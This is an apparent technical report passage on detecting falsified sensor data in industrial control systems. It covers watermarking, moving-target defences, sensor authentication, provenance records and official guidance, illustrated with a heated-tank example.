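The operator's advantage over an attacker depends on how much more accurate the operator's model is. Suppose the operator's estimate of the tank's coefficient has a typical error of e, and the record is long enough that random variation no longer matters. Genuine readings will then disagree with the operator's model by about e. To avoid frequent false alarms, the operator has to tolerate disagreements of up to about 3e.

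A false stream contains the attacker's coefficient instead of the tank's. If the attacker's typical error is ten times the operator's, about 77 per cent of false streams will fall outside the tolerance; if it is three times the operator's, about 34 per cent will. If the two models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, only about 3 per cent will, compared with 0.3 per cent of genuine streams. If the attacker has copied the operator's model, none will.

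A better model therefore helps most against attackers who rely on short recordings or rough simulations. It also limits what an attacker can do by adding small errors to genuine readings, as the pH experiment showed. These benefits disappear if the attacker has an equally good model and can replace every reading that the detector receives.

The operator's best remaining evidence is then a measurement the attacker cannot alter, such as one from a separate thermometer with its own connection. Without one, the operator needs to either give the tank an input that the twin cannot predict or prove that the readings came from the probe.

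## Detecting false data by probing the physical system

A perfect twin that replaces every sensor and follows every command will pass any test that only examines the readings. To get new evidence, the operator can make a small, secret change to the physical system and check whether the readings reflect it. If they come from a twin that did not receive the change, they will lack the effect that the real tank's readings would show.

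The usual change is a *watermark*, a small secret random signal added to the control input. In the heated tank, the watermark makes the heater supply slightly more or less heat at each step than the controller requested.

### A defence against replay

In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) defended against replayed sensor data by adding a random signal, called a watermark, to the control input. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare this signal to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is new. Replayed data contain the effects of old watermarks but not of the current one.

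For the tank, let g[k] be the controller's ordinary heater command and e[k] the watermark, so that u[k] = g[k] + e[k]. Suppose the watermark has a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for the tank's disturbances. It typically changes the heating by about 0.3 degrees per step. The operator knows its value and includes it in the prediction:

r[k+1] = y[k+1] − (0.9·y[k] + g[k] + e[k])

For genuine data, this residual is still the disturbance, with a variance of 1. If a twin receives the ordinary command but not the watermark, its residual is w'[k] − e[k], where w' is the twin's own random disturbance, so the variance is 1.1.

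In the variance test, the difference of 0.1 reaches three standard errors after 1,800 readings, or 30 minutes at one reading a second. The correlation test now multiplies each residual by the watermark from the same step, instead of by the previous reading, and averages the products. The average is close to 0 for genuine data and −0.1 for the twin. Its standard error is √(0.1/n), so the twin's average is three standard errors from 0 after 90 readings.

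Detecting 95 per cent of such streams with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 300 readings with the correlation test and 6,100 with the variance test.

*Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (Salimi, Dey and Ahlén, 2018) shows why it helps to use the watermark's values as well as the residual. The paper uses a cumulative-sum test whose average detection delay has an approximate upper limit inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the tank, the divergence is 0.0023 nats per reading if the test uses only the residual, and 0.05 if it also uses the watermark. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit falls from about 3,900 readings to about 180.

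The watermark would expose the twin that reported normal temperatures after the heater burned out. But a missing watermark does not prove the readings are false, because a burned-out heater cannot apply the watermark either. The average residual distinguishes the two cases, since it is about −2 if the readings are genuine and the heater has failed, and about 0 if they come from a twin with a working heater.

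### Two tests and a guarantee

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) extended the defence from replay attacks to any kind of false reading. The attacker in this paper controls every sensor, sees the true measurements, and knows the system's equation, the control rule and the watermark's distribution, but not the watermark's actual values.

The controller runs two tests. For the tank, they are:

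1. Subtract the watermark's effect. The average squared residual must be 1, the variance of the disturbances.
2. Leave the watermark's effect in. The average squared residual must be 1.1, the variance of the disturbances and watermark combined.

The operator needs both tests because an attacker could adjust a twin's random disturbances to pass either one alone.

| Stream | Test 1 (should be 1.0) | Test 2 (should be 1.1) |
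|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Twin with a disturbance variance of 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Twin with a disturbance variance of 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Twin with a disturbance variance of 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Replay under the same heater setting | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If a stream passes both tests, its residuals must also be uncorrelated with the watermark. For systems with several inputs and sensors, Satchidanandan and Kumar check this correlation directly instead of using the first test.

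They define the *distortion* as the difference between the disturbance that the readings imply and the real one. They prove that if a stream passes both tests in the long run, the distortion's power, meaning its average square, must be zero.

The proof relies on the attacker being unable to separate the watermark from the disturbance, since the attacker can work out only their sum from the true temperature. If a distortion based on that sum is correlated with the disturbance, it is also correlated with the watermark, which the two tests rule out. A distortion uncorrelated with both would increase the variance of the residual, so the first test would detect it unless its power was zero.

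Seeing the true temperatures therefore helps the attacker very little. If the attacker uses them to make the best possible estimate of each real disturbance and replaces it with an invented one, the correlation test reaches three standard errors after about 110 readings instead of 90, by the same calculation as before.

For a stable system such as the tank, the guarantee also means that the average squared difference between the reported and true temperatures must be zero in the long run.

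### Where the guarantee stops

A long-run average reveals little about a short attack, because false readings that last an hour add nothing to an average over unlimited time. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* that attacks of limited duration might escape detection.

In practice, the operator must run the tests on batches of recent readings and accept some false alarms and missed detections. Satchidanandan and Kumar note that an attacker may behave honestly for a long time before attacking, so passing the tests does not clear a sensor permanently. In their simulation, the sensor began to send false readings at step 4,500, and the test statistic then rose steadily. The watermark was as strong as the plant's own disturbances, so it doubled the variance of the output.

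In an unstable system, the reported state can drift away from the true one even when distortion power is zero. With the false camera images described earlier, for example, the error in the vehicle's position keeps growing after the first image but does not distort the residuals, and the watermark still appears in the readings as expected. Weerakkody and colleagues and Porter and colleagues both warn that watermarking misses some attacks of this kind, whose effect on the residuals does not depend on the operator's input.

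The proof also assumes a linear system whose coefficients and noise the operator knows exactly. *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (Olfat, Sloan and colleagues, 2020) points out that exact knowledge of measurement noise is hard to guarantee. For example, a vehicle's laser scanner may become less accurate in bad weather. The paper's version of the tests needs only a range of possible noise levels, which may change slowly.

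The tank has a similar problem. If draughts raise the variance of the real disturbances from 1 to 1.1, the first test gives the same result as for a twin without the watermark. The correlation test is more reliable here because the draughts are unrelated to the watermark.

Porter and colleagues adapted the tests to systems whose equations change over time, such as a moving vehicle, and tried them in simulation. Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof for disturbances that are not normally distributed requires a watermark with the same distribution and strength as the disturbances. For the tank, such a watermark would double the variance of the temperature.

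### The cost of a watermark

The watermark disturbs the equipment. A watermark with a variance of 0.1 raises the variance of the tank's temperature by 10 per cent, from 5.26 to 5.79, and the typical deviation from 2.3 to 2.4 degrees. A weaker watermark disturbs the tank less but takes longer to reveal false data.

| Variance of the watermark | Increase in temperature variance | Correlation test, at one reading a second | Variance test, at one reading a second |
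|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 18 readings (18 seconds) | 72 readings (72 seconds) |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90 (90 seconds) | 1,800 (30 minutes) |
| 0.01 | 1% | 900 (15 minutes) | 180,000 (50 hours) |

How much loss of control performance is acceptable depends on the equipment. A water heater can tolerate small random changes in power, but a machine that cuts metal precisely may not. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014) presents the choice of watermark as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to make detection as likely as possible for a given loss of control performance.

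Weerakkody and colleagues tested a watermark in a simulation of four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. In their main replay example, the watermark raised the control cost, a combined measure of deviations and pumping effort, by 30 per cent. Their detector checked the size of ten residuals at a time, and such a short test requires a strong watermark. In the heated tank, with a watermark variance of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the same kind of test would flag only about 12 per cent of replayed batches.

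The operator can also apply the watermark only some of the time. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes several such methods, including a periodic schedule, a limit on the average number of watermarks, and a rule that sets the probability of a watermark based on the latest residual.

For the tank, a fixed schedule reduces the number of readings needed for the variance test but not for the correlation test. Suppose the operator applies the watermark of 0.1 for a tenth of the time, so its average cost falls to 1 per cent. The correlation test then needs 900 readings in total, the same as with a continuous watermark of 0.01. The variance test needs 18,000, a tenth of the number needed with that continuous watermark.

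### Keeping the watermark secret

A twin that receives the watermark along with the ordinary heater command passes both of Satchidanandan and Kumar's tests. Weerakkody and colleagues say that an attacker who knows the inputs can completely break the defence, and they recommend encrypting the commands to at least some of the actuators.

The random numbers must also be hard to predict. Software usually produces them with a formula that starts from a secret value called a seed. Weerakkody and colleagues warn that an insider who knows the plant and has past records could work out a weak formula's settings and predict every later watermark. They recommend a generator designed for cryptography.

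An operator who uses a digital twin for monitoring may have to give it the watermark so that it can predict the readings correctly. An attacker who controls that twin then has the watermark too. Running the watermark test on a separate computer would avoid this.

A watermark can help engineers check old readings before they train a model on them, but only if they have kept a record of its values. If they store those values in the historian beside the temperatures, anyone with permission to edit the historian could fabricate temperatures that show the expected response to the watermark. The watermark record therefore needs separate access controls for as long as anyone relies on it.

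### The digital-twin objection

Davis, Kish and Singh (2024), in *Smart Grids Secured by Dynamic Watermarking*, argue that an adversary with an accurate digital twin of a power grid and access to the grid's genuine readings can defeat watermarking by sending false readings in which the watermark still appears. Their argument assumes that the adversary can read and replace messages between the sensors and the controller because the links are not securely authenticated. They accept that secure authentication would stop the attack, but question whether anyone would then need a watermark.

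Satchidanandan and Kumar also assume an attacker who knows the system and sees the genuine readings, yet they prove that any undetected distortion must have zero power. The two results are compatible because Davis and colleagues focus on whether the watermark appears in the false readings, while Satchidanandan and Kumar's first test also checks whether the rest of each reading is consistent with the system's equation.

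Suppose a false stream from the tank contains the watermark's full effect but always reads 10 degrees too high. It passes the correlation test. However, a tank that was really 10 degrees hotter would lose one more degree at every step, so its temperature should fall unless the heater supplied more heat. The false readings do not fall, so the residuals average 1 too high. The average squared residual is therefore 2 instead of 1, a difference that reaches three standard errors after 18 readings.

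Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the stream reads 2 degrees too high, the average squared residual is only 1.04, and the first test needs about 11,250 readings, or just over three hours. Averaging the residuals would reveal the same error after 225 readings. An operator should therefore check the average residual as well as running the two watermark tests.

Davis and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that monitors a transformer for overheating. A false rise in temperature could pass as an equipment failure. Satchidanandan and Kumar's method does not distinguish a faulty sensor from a malicious one, so the operator could not tell from an alarm which of the two had caused it. If the watermark was intact, the operator might take that as evidence that the overheating was real and disconnect a healthy transformer.

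The objection therefore shows that a watermark alone does not prove that a reading is genuine. It does not refute the guarantee, which also requires the readings to fit the system's normal behaviour. Davis and colleagues illustrate their argument with an example signal but do not run Satchidanandan and Kumar's two tests on it.

Authenticated links would not make watermarks redundant either. As Weerakkody and colleagues point out, such links cannot reveal physical interference with a sensor. If someone moved the tank's probe into a bucket of warm water, an authenticated link would deliver accurate readings of the bucket instead of the tank, but those readings would not respond to the watermark.

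### Changing the system itself

A *moving-target defence* changes part of the system on a secret schedule, so that an attacker's model keeps going out of date. It can expose some attacks that a watermark misses. Porter and colleagues describe three main kinds, which switch between redundant sensors, change the control strategy, or change how the physical system behaves. Switching sensors works well only if the attacker controls just a few of them.

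Suppose the operator can use a valve to increase the tank's heat loss, which lowers the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.85. A twin that still uses 0.90 will report temperatures that fall too slowly. At 20 degrees above the surroundings, the error adds 0.05 × 20, or 1 degree, to each residual. The average residual reaches three standard errors after nine readings.

But holding the real tank at 20 degrees with the valve open requires 3 degrees of warming per step instead of 2. An attacker who can read the heater commands could infer the valve's position from this 50 per cent increase in heat.

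Weerakkody and colleagues propose leaving the main equipment unchanged and attaching a separate device to it. The device might contain a simple circuit whose electrical properties change according to a secret random sequence. Its output would depend on both these properties and the state of the equipment. An attacker who falsified the ordinary sensor readings would also have to falsify the device's output to match, without knowing the sequence.

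They compare this output to a message authentication code, a short code that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone who changes the message without knowing the key is unlikely to produce the right code for the changed version.

The researchers tested the idea on the four simulated water tanks, adding four hidden variables and two extra sensor outputs. The attacker altered the pump commands and tried to remove the effects from the readings. An attacker who knew the changing properties could shift the water levels significantly without detection. When the attacker knew only the probability distribution of those properties, the detector easily detected even small changes, although the researchers had set its false alarm rate at one in ten million.

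In this simulation, the properties changed at every time step, leaving the attacker almost no time to learn them. In real equipment, they may have to change more slowly. Weerakkody and colleagues left open how well the defence would work against an attacker who uses machine learning between changes, and had not yet built the device.

According to Porter and colleagues, changing the behaviour of the physical system can in principle reveal every type of attack they consider. The operator must be able either to change the equipment or to give the added device a secure way to measure the equipment's state. In the second case, the defence depends on a trustworthy measurement, which the operator may not have.

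*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes moving-target defences and watermarks within one mathematical framework. It proposes varying part of the controller over time to make it harder for an attacker to learn a model of the plant.

### Trials on physical equipment

In *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested watermarks on full-size cars, but not against an attacker. They wanted a roadside computer to identify which car on its radar had sent a particular network message, so that it could send warnings to the right car.

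A self-driving car travelled along a runway at a target speed of 10 metres per second. Its computer added a new random value to the brake command every tenth of a second and sent the same values to the roadside computer. A person drove a second car about 2 metres behind, so the two had similar speeds. A commercial traffic radar measured both.

The roadside computer applied Satchidanandan and Kumar's two tests to each car's speed, averaging the results over 20 measurements, or about two seconds. The self-driving car's speed fitted the watermark better, so the computer could match the car to its messages. The researchers had obtained similar results with two miniature vehicles in a laboratory.

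The trial shows that a small watermark can remain detectable after passing through a real car's brakes and an independent radar. It is much weaker evidence of security, because the researchers assumed that both cars were honest and the self-driving car shared its watermark over the network. There were also only two cars to choose from, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

Ko and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of watermarking as a defence for vehicles, chemical processes and power grids. *DynaMark* (2025) describes an attempt to automate the choice of watermark in machine-tool controllers using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

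### Sensors that emit a signal and sensors that do not

Some sensors allow a different kind of probe because they emit their own signal. A radar transmits pulses and calculates an object's distance from the time each echo takes to return. In a *challenge–response check*, the radar changes its signal unpredictably and tests whether the echoes change accordingly. For example, it can skip pulses at random. An echo that arrives when the radar has sent nothing must have another source.

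If the radar skips 10 per cent of its pulses, an attacker who sends a false echo for every scheduled pulse has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection over 44 pulses. The operator loses a tenth of the measurements, but the check does not disturb any other equipment.

A more capable attacker could wait for each pulse before replying. This avoids false echoes during the gaps, but the reply takes time. Each microsecond of delay makes an object appear 150 metres farther away, so the attacker cannot easily simulate an object closer than the attacker's transmitter. An attacker near the radar could still simulate a distant object.

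The check protects only the part of the system that the signal passes through. An attacker who replaces the radar's digital output and knows which pulses the radar skipped can include the correct gaps in the false data. The sequence of skipped pulses therefore has to be kept secret, just as a watermark does.

A purely passive sensor cannot be checked this way. A weather station's thermometer measures air that its operator does not control, and a satellite-navigation receiver only picks up signals from distant transmitters. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about devices that count people in a street. A city cannot add a secret random number of pedestrians and check whether the count changes.

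An operator could put a small heater beside the weather station's thermometer and switch it on at random times. If the readings rose at those times, that would be evidence that they came from that thermometer, but not that they represented the weather. If someone warmed the air with another device, as investigators suspect happened in Paris, the thermometer would still respond correctly to the operator's heater. The test would also spoil some genuine measurements.

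## Authenticating the sensor and recording where data came from

A weather station or the tank's probe can attach evidence to each reading that shows which instrument sent it and when, even where the operator cannot add a secret signal to what is being measured, as with the weather. Checking this evidence does not depend on whether the readings look normal, so it can expose data from a perfect twin, which no test of the readings alone would catch.

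### Tags, signatures and counters

Suppose the electronics attached to the tank's probe share a secret key, a long random number, with the historian. Before sending a reading, the device uses this key to calculate a message authentication code, or tag:

tag = MAC(key, device name, counter, time, value, label)

The historian recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

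Because both sides hold the same key, anyone who controls the historian can also create valid tags. A *digital signature* avoids this because the device signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Engineers who train a model months later can then verify the readings without trusting the historian.

Neither method stops a replay by itself, because an old message still has a valid tag. The device therefore numbers each message in sequence, and the historian accepts only numbers higher than the last. If sensors had signed and numbered their own readings, a recording such as Stuxnet's 21-second loop would have failed this check.

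The counter has to keep its value through a power cut, or old messages could become valid again after a restart. It must also be long enough not to run out too soon, because the device needs a new key when it does. A 32-bit counter lasts 136 years at one reading a second, but only 50 days at the 1,000 readings a second used in the vehicle simulations.

A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. If an attacker holds back every reading for ten steps and then delivers them in order, the readings still pass the counter check. To detect the delay, the historian needs a signed timestamp from a reliable clock. Voas and colleagues list accurate timestamps for both the physical object and its twin among the conditions for trusting a twin. Clocks can also be wrong, and false satellite-navigation signals can make a clock wrong if it gets its time from satellites.

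The historian can avoid relying on the device's clock by sending the device a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed reply must include. This requires an extra message for each check.

### Hardware-held keys and attestation

If the private key is stored in ordinary memory, an intruder can copy it and sign a twin's readings on another computer. A security chip prevents this by signing messages internally and never releasing the key. But an intruder who can run code on the device can still get the chip to sign false values.

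*Attestation* helps detect altered software. When the device starts, a protected component calculates a *hash* of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The component signs this hash together with a random number from the operator's computer. That computer then compares the hash with a list of approved versions. A match shows that the device loaded approved software when it started, but the software may still have flaws, and someone may have exploited one since.

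### A record of what happened to each value

A signature identifies the sender, but a training program also needs to know what kind of value it has received. A lineage record gives each value one of four labels:

- *measured*, for a value that came from a sensor
- *corrected*, for a measurement that someone has adjusted
- *estimated*, for a value calculated to fill a gap or replace a suspect reading
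- *simulated*, for a value from a model run that does not describe the real system at that moment.

The twin should have its own key. If it shared the probe's key, a software error could make an estimate look like a real measurement. With separate keys, an estimate that has lost its label still has the twin's signature. Programs should also treat a missing label as unknown, unlike the data formats that treat a missing status code as Good.

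*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who revises it signs the new version. If the database fails a certificate check at the start of a training run, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

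One way to build such a record is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h[k] = H(h[k−1], entry k)

Changing an old temperature reading changes its hash and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole database could recalculate the chain, so the operator needs to keep a recent hash somewhere that person cannot alter. Voas and colleagues suggest a similar protection against counterfeit twins. A developer could publish a hash of the twin's definition, the file that specifies what it models, and users could compare that hash with the hash of their own copy. Voas and colleagues warn that an attacker might also change the web page that holds the published hash, so they suggest using a blockchain or separate offline copies.

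### Following one reading

Suppose the probe's device signs a reading of 20.8 degrees along with the counter number 5,001. The historian last accepted number 5,000, and it rejects any reading more than two seconds old.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of this device's key signed exactly this message | Someone may have stolen the key or altered the device |
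| Counter | The historian has not accepted this message before | The message may have arrived late |
| Timestamp | The device signed it within the last two seconds | Either clock may be wrong |
| Attestation | The device loaded approved software when it last started | An intruder may have exploited a flaw since then |
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed the entry since the operator saved an outside copy of the hash | The value may have been false when it arrived |
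| Label | The signer classified the value as measured | The signer may have used the wrong label |

A calibration test later shows that the probe reads 0.3 degrees low. An engineer adds a new entry of 21.1, labelled "corrected", signs it and links it to the original 20.8. A program recalibrating the twin can use the corrected value, and an investigator can still find the original reading.

Calculations also have to preserve the labels. If an hourly average combines 50 measurements with 10 estimates from the twin, calling the result "measured" hides the estimates. A safer approach is to label the average "estimated" and keep links to all 60 inputs, so that the recalibration program can use the 50 measurements and leave out the twin's own output.

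### What a valid signature does not prove

None of these checks shows that the tank was at 20.8 degrees. A reading's signature is still valid if the probe reads 2 degrees low or if someone has moved it out of the tank.

The wire between the probe and the electronics that sign its readings may also be unprotected. It carries the probe's raw signal, which is a small voltage. If an attacker connects another voltage source to the wire, the device will convert the false voltage into a temperature and sign it. Building the electronics into the probe makes this harder.

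The NSA guidance describes a similar limit for *content credentials*, signed records of how someone made or edited a media file. These records help a reader judge whether a file is authentic but do not establish that its content is true.

How these measures affect false data depends on where it enters the system. The table applies when devices sign their own readings, security chips hold the keys, and the operator uses all the checks above.

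| Route for false data | Effect of the checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heating or moving the sensor | Unaffected | The device signs an accurate reading of the wrong conditions |
| Altering or replaying messages in transit | Stopped | The signature or counter is wrong |
| Delaying or blocking messages | Made harder to hide | Timestamps and missing counter numbers reveal it, but the data are still late or missing |
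| Replacing readings at a gateway | Stopped | The gateway does not have the sensor's key |
| Running code on the signing device | Made harder | Attestation may reveal altered software |
| Editing the historian | Made harder | Changes break the signatures or the hash chain, but an intruder can still delete data |
| Inventing devices in a crowd-sourced service | Made harder | Each false identity needs a registered device, although a cart full of real phones would pass |
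| Passing off a twin's output as a measurement | Stopped | The twin does not have the probe's key |
| Corrupting a twin's forecasts or reports | Unaffected | The twin signs its own false output |
| Storing simulated values by accident | Made harder | Labels and separate keys identify them, unless someone labels them wrongly at the start |

These protections overlap only partly with watermarks, which can reveal some physical interference that a signature cannot.

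### Old protocols, delay and cost

Many industrial networks cannot yet make these checks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports in its guide *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* that most such networks have neither authentication nor encryption. Secure versions of several common protocols exist, but operators often leave the security features off to simplify installation or keep older equipment working. The news site MeriTalk quotes CISA as saying that secure versions have been available for over two decades.

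CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy, to find out why so few use secure operational technology (OT) protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus licence fees. Operators also worry that signing messages will delay them, though this is a concern rather than a measured result. One standard for electrical substations allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, and signing them on a slow processor might push them past that limit. CISA has urged manufacturers to publish performance tests.

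The tank's probe sends one reading a second, so even a slow signing method would keep up. The vehicle simulations produce 1,000 readings a second, but a device that took 3 milliseconds to create each signature could sign at most 333 in that time. It could instead sign each second's readings as a single batch. That would suit a training set, but a recipient might have to wait up to a second to verify a reading, which is far too long for a protective relay.

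Message size is a further limit in vehicles. The original version of the CAN bus, the network that connects components in many cars, carries at most 8 bytes of data per message, while a 128-bit tag takes 16. Designers can shorten the tag, but shorter tags are easier to guess. At 1,000 attempts a second, an attacker would need about 4.7 hours on average to guess one 24-bit tag. By then, the recipient would have rejected nearly 17 million messages, which should be enough to reveal the attack.

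Old equipment can also stay in place if a gateway signs its messages. Help Net Security notes that this protects only the part of the network the gateway covers. If the probe sends unsigned readings to the gateway, the signature can't confirm that the forwarded readings match what the probe sent.

Operators have to issue keys, replace them and cancel stolen ones throughout the life of the equipment, and most of the operators CISA interviewed found this difficult. Signing systems also use certificates, which link a public key to a device and expire after a set time. Operators fear that an expired certificate could make equipment discard a critical safety message, and some have considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. In its zero-trust guide, CISA prefers signing to full encryption, partly because an expired certificate need not stop communication if the messages remain readable.

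A controller could raise an alarm but still accept readings that fail the authentication check, while the historian labels them "unverified" and the training program excludes them. This keeps the plant running and protects the training data, but the controller may act on false readings. An attacker could exploit the exception by removing the signatures.

Future quantum computers could break many of the signatures in use today. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that the vulnerable cryptography authenticates senders and recipients as well as encrypting data. A common signature takes 64 bytes, but one under the quantum-resistant standard ML-DSA takes at least 2,420, so signing every reading from the tank's probe would add about 209 megabytes a day instead of 5.5. The NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for datasets, where one signature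 can cover many readings and the extra space hardly matters.

### Official guidance and binding rules

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is not legally binding. Voas and colleagues, writing for NIST, recommend public, standardised encryption for data travelling from sensors to a twin, and separate checks that nobody has altered the data. They also suggest that operators of critical systems might build several twins independently and use a program to choose between their outputs. This could expose an error in one twin or an attack on it, but not a false sensor stream that all the twins received, because they could all produce the same wrong temperature.

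Some of the NSA's advice on training data is less useful against realistic fake readings. The agency recommends removing statistically unusual data before training, which would leave a twin's normal-looking readings in place and might delete real records of a failure. It also suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it would mistake slow poisoning for drift.

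The NSA guidance also recommends protecting privacy by replacing sensitive data with realistic substitutes that keep the same distribution. If these substitutes are not labeled, a later user could mistake them for measurements, as could happen with a digital twin's output.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written by agencies from seven countries, advises industrial plant operators to guard against deliberate and accidental data poisoning and against dependence on synthetic data. It also recommends sending data out to AI systems without giving them lasting access to the plant's network, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing, not industrial equipment.

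Operators can turn some of this advice into obligations for their suppliers. The guidance recommends contracts requiring suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, and a policy limiting how suppliers use the plant's data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose duties take effect in stages, goes further by requiring makers of many connected products to protect stored and transmitted data from unauthorised changes. A compliant product could still send accurate readings from a probe in the wrong place.

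### An observation the intruder does not control

Operators need another measurement to check whether the tank is really at 20.8 degrees. CISA's guidance on AI advises them to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as human senses, separate vibration or temperature sensors, and voltage readings.

Even occasional checks can catch simulated readings. Suppose a worker reads a thermometer on the side of the tank three times a day. The thermometer's typical error is 0.5 degrees, so the worker reports any reading that differs from the historian's by more than 1.5 degrees. With a genuine probe, the worker would make about three false reports a year. A twin that modelled the tank perfectly but generated its own random disturbances would pass a single check about 35 per cent of the time, and all three checks in a day only about 4 per cent of the time. If the heater had burned out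 and the twin still reported 20 degrees above the surroundings, the first check after the tank cooled would expose it.

Manual checks are much less likely to catch a brief falsification. Evenly spaced checks have only a 2.5 per cent chance of coinciding with a 12-minute jump like the one in Paris. In that case, neighbouring weather stations provided better evidence because they recorded the temperature throughout.

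Two observations are independent if the same intruder cannot alter both. A second digital thermometer of a different make adds little protection if both thermometers send unsigned readings through one compromised gateway. A satellite image of a reservoir's shoreline measures the water level less precisely than an electronic gauge, but an intruder in the plant's network cannot change the image. The officers who checked NORAD's false missile warning relied on the same principle when they contacted the satellite and radar sites directly.

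The comparison also has to happen outside the compromised system. If the worker types the thermometer reading into the historian and a program there compares the two values, an intruder who controls the historian can change either one. Manual control has a similar weakness. The control-room displays may show the same false temperatures that misled the automatic controller, so the worker needs to be able to read the thermometer at the tank.
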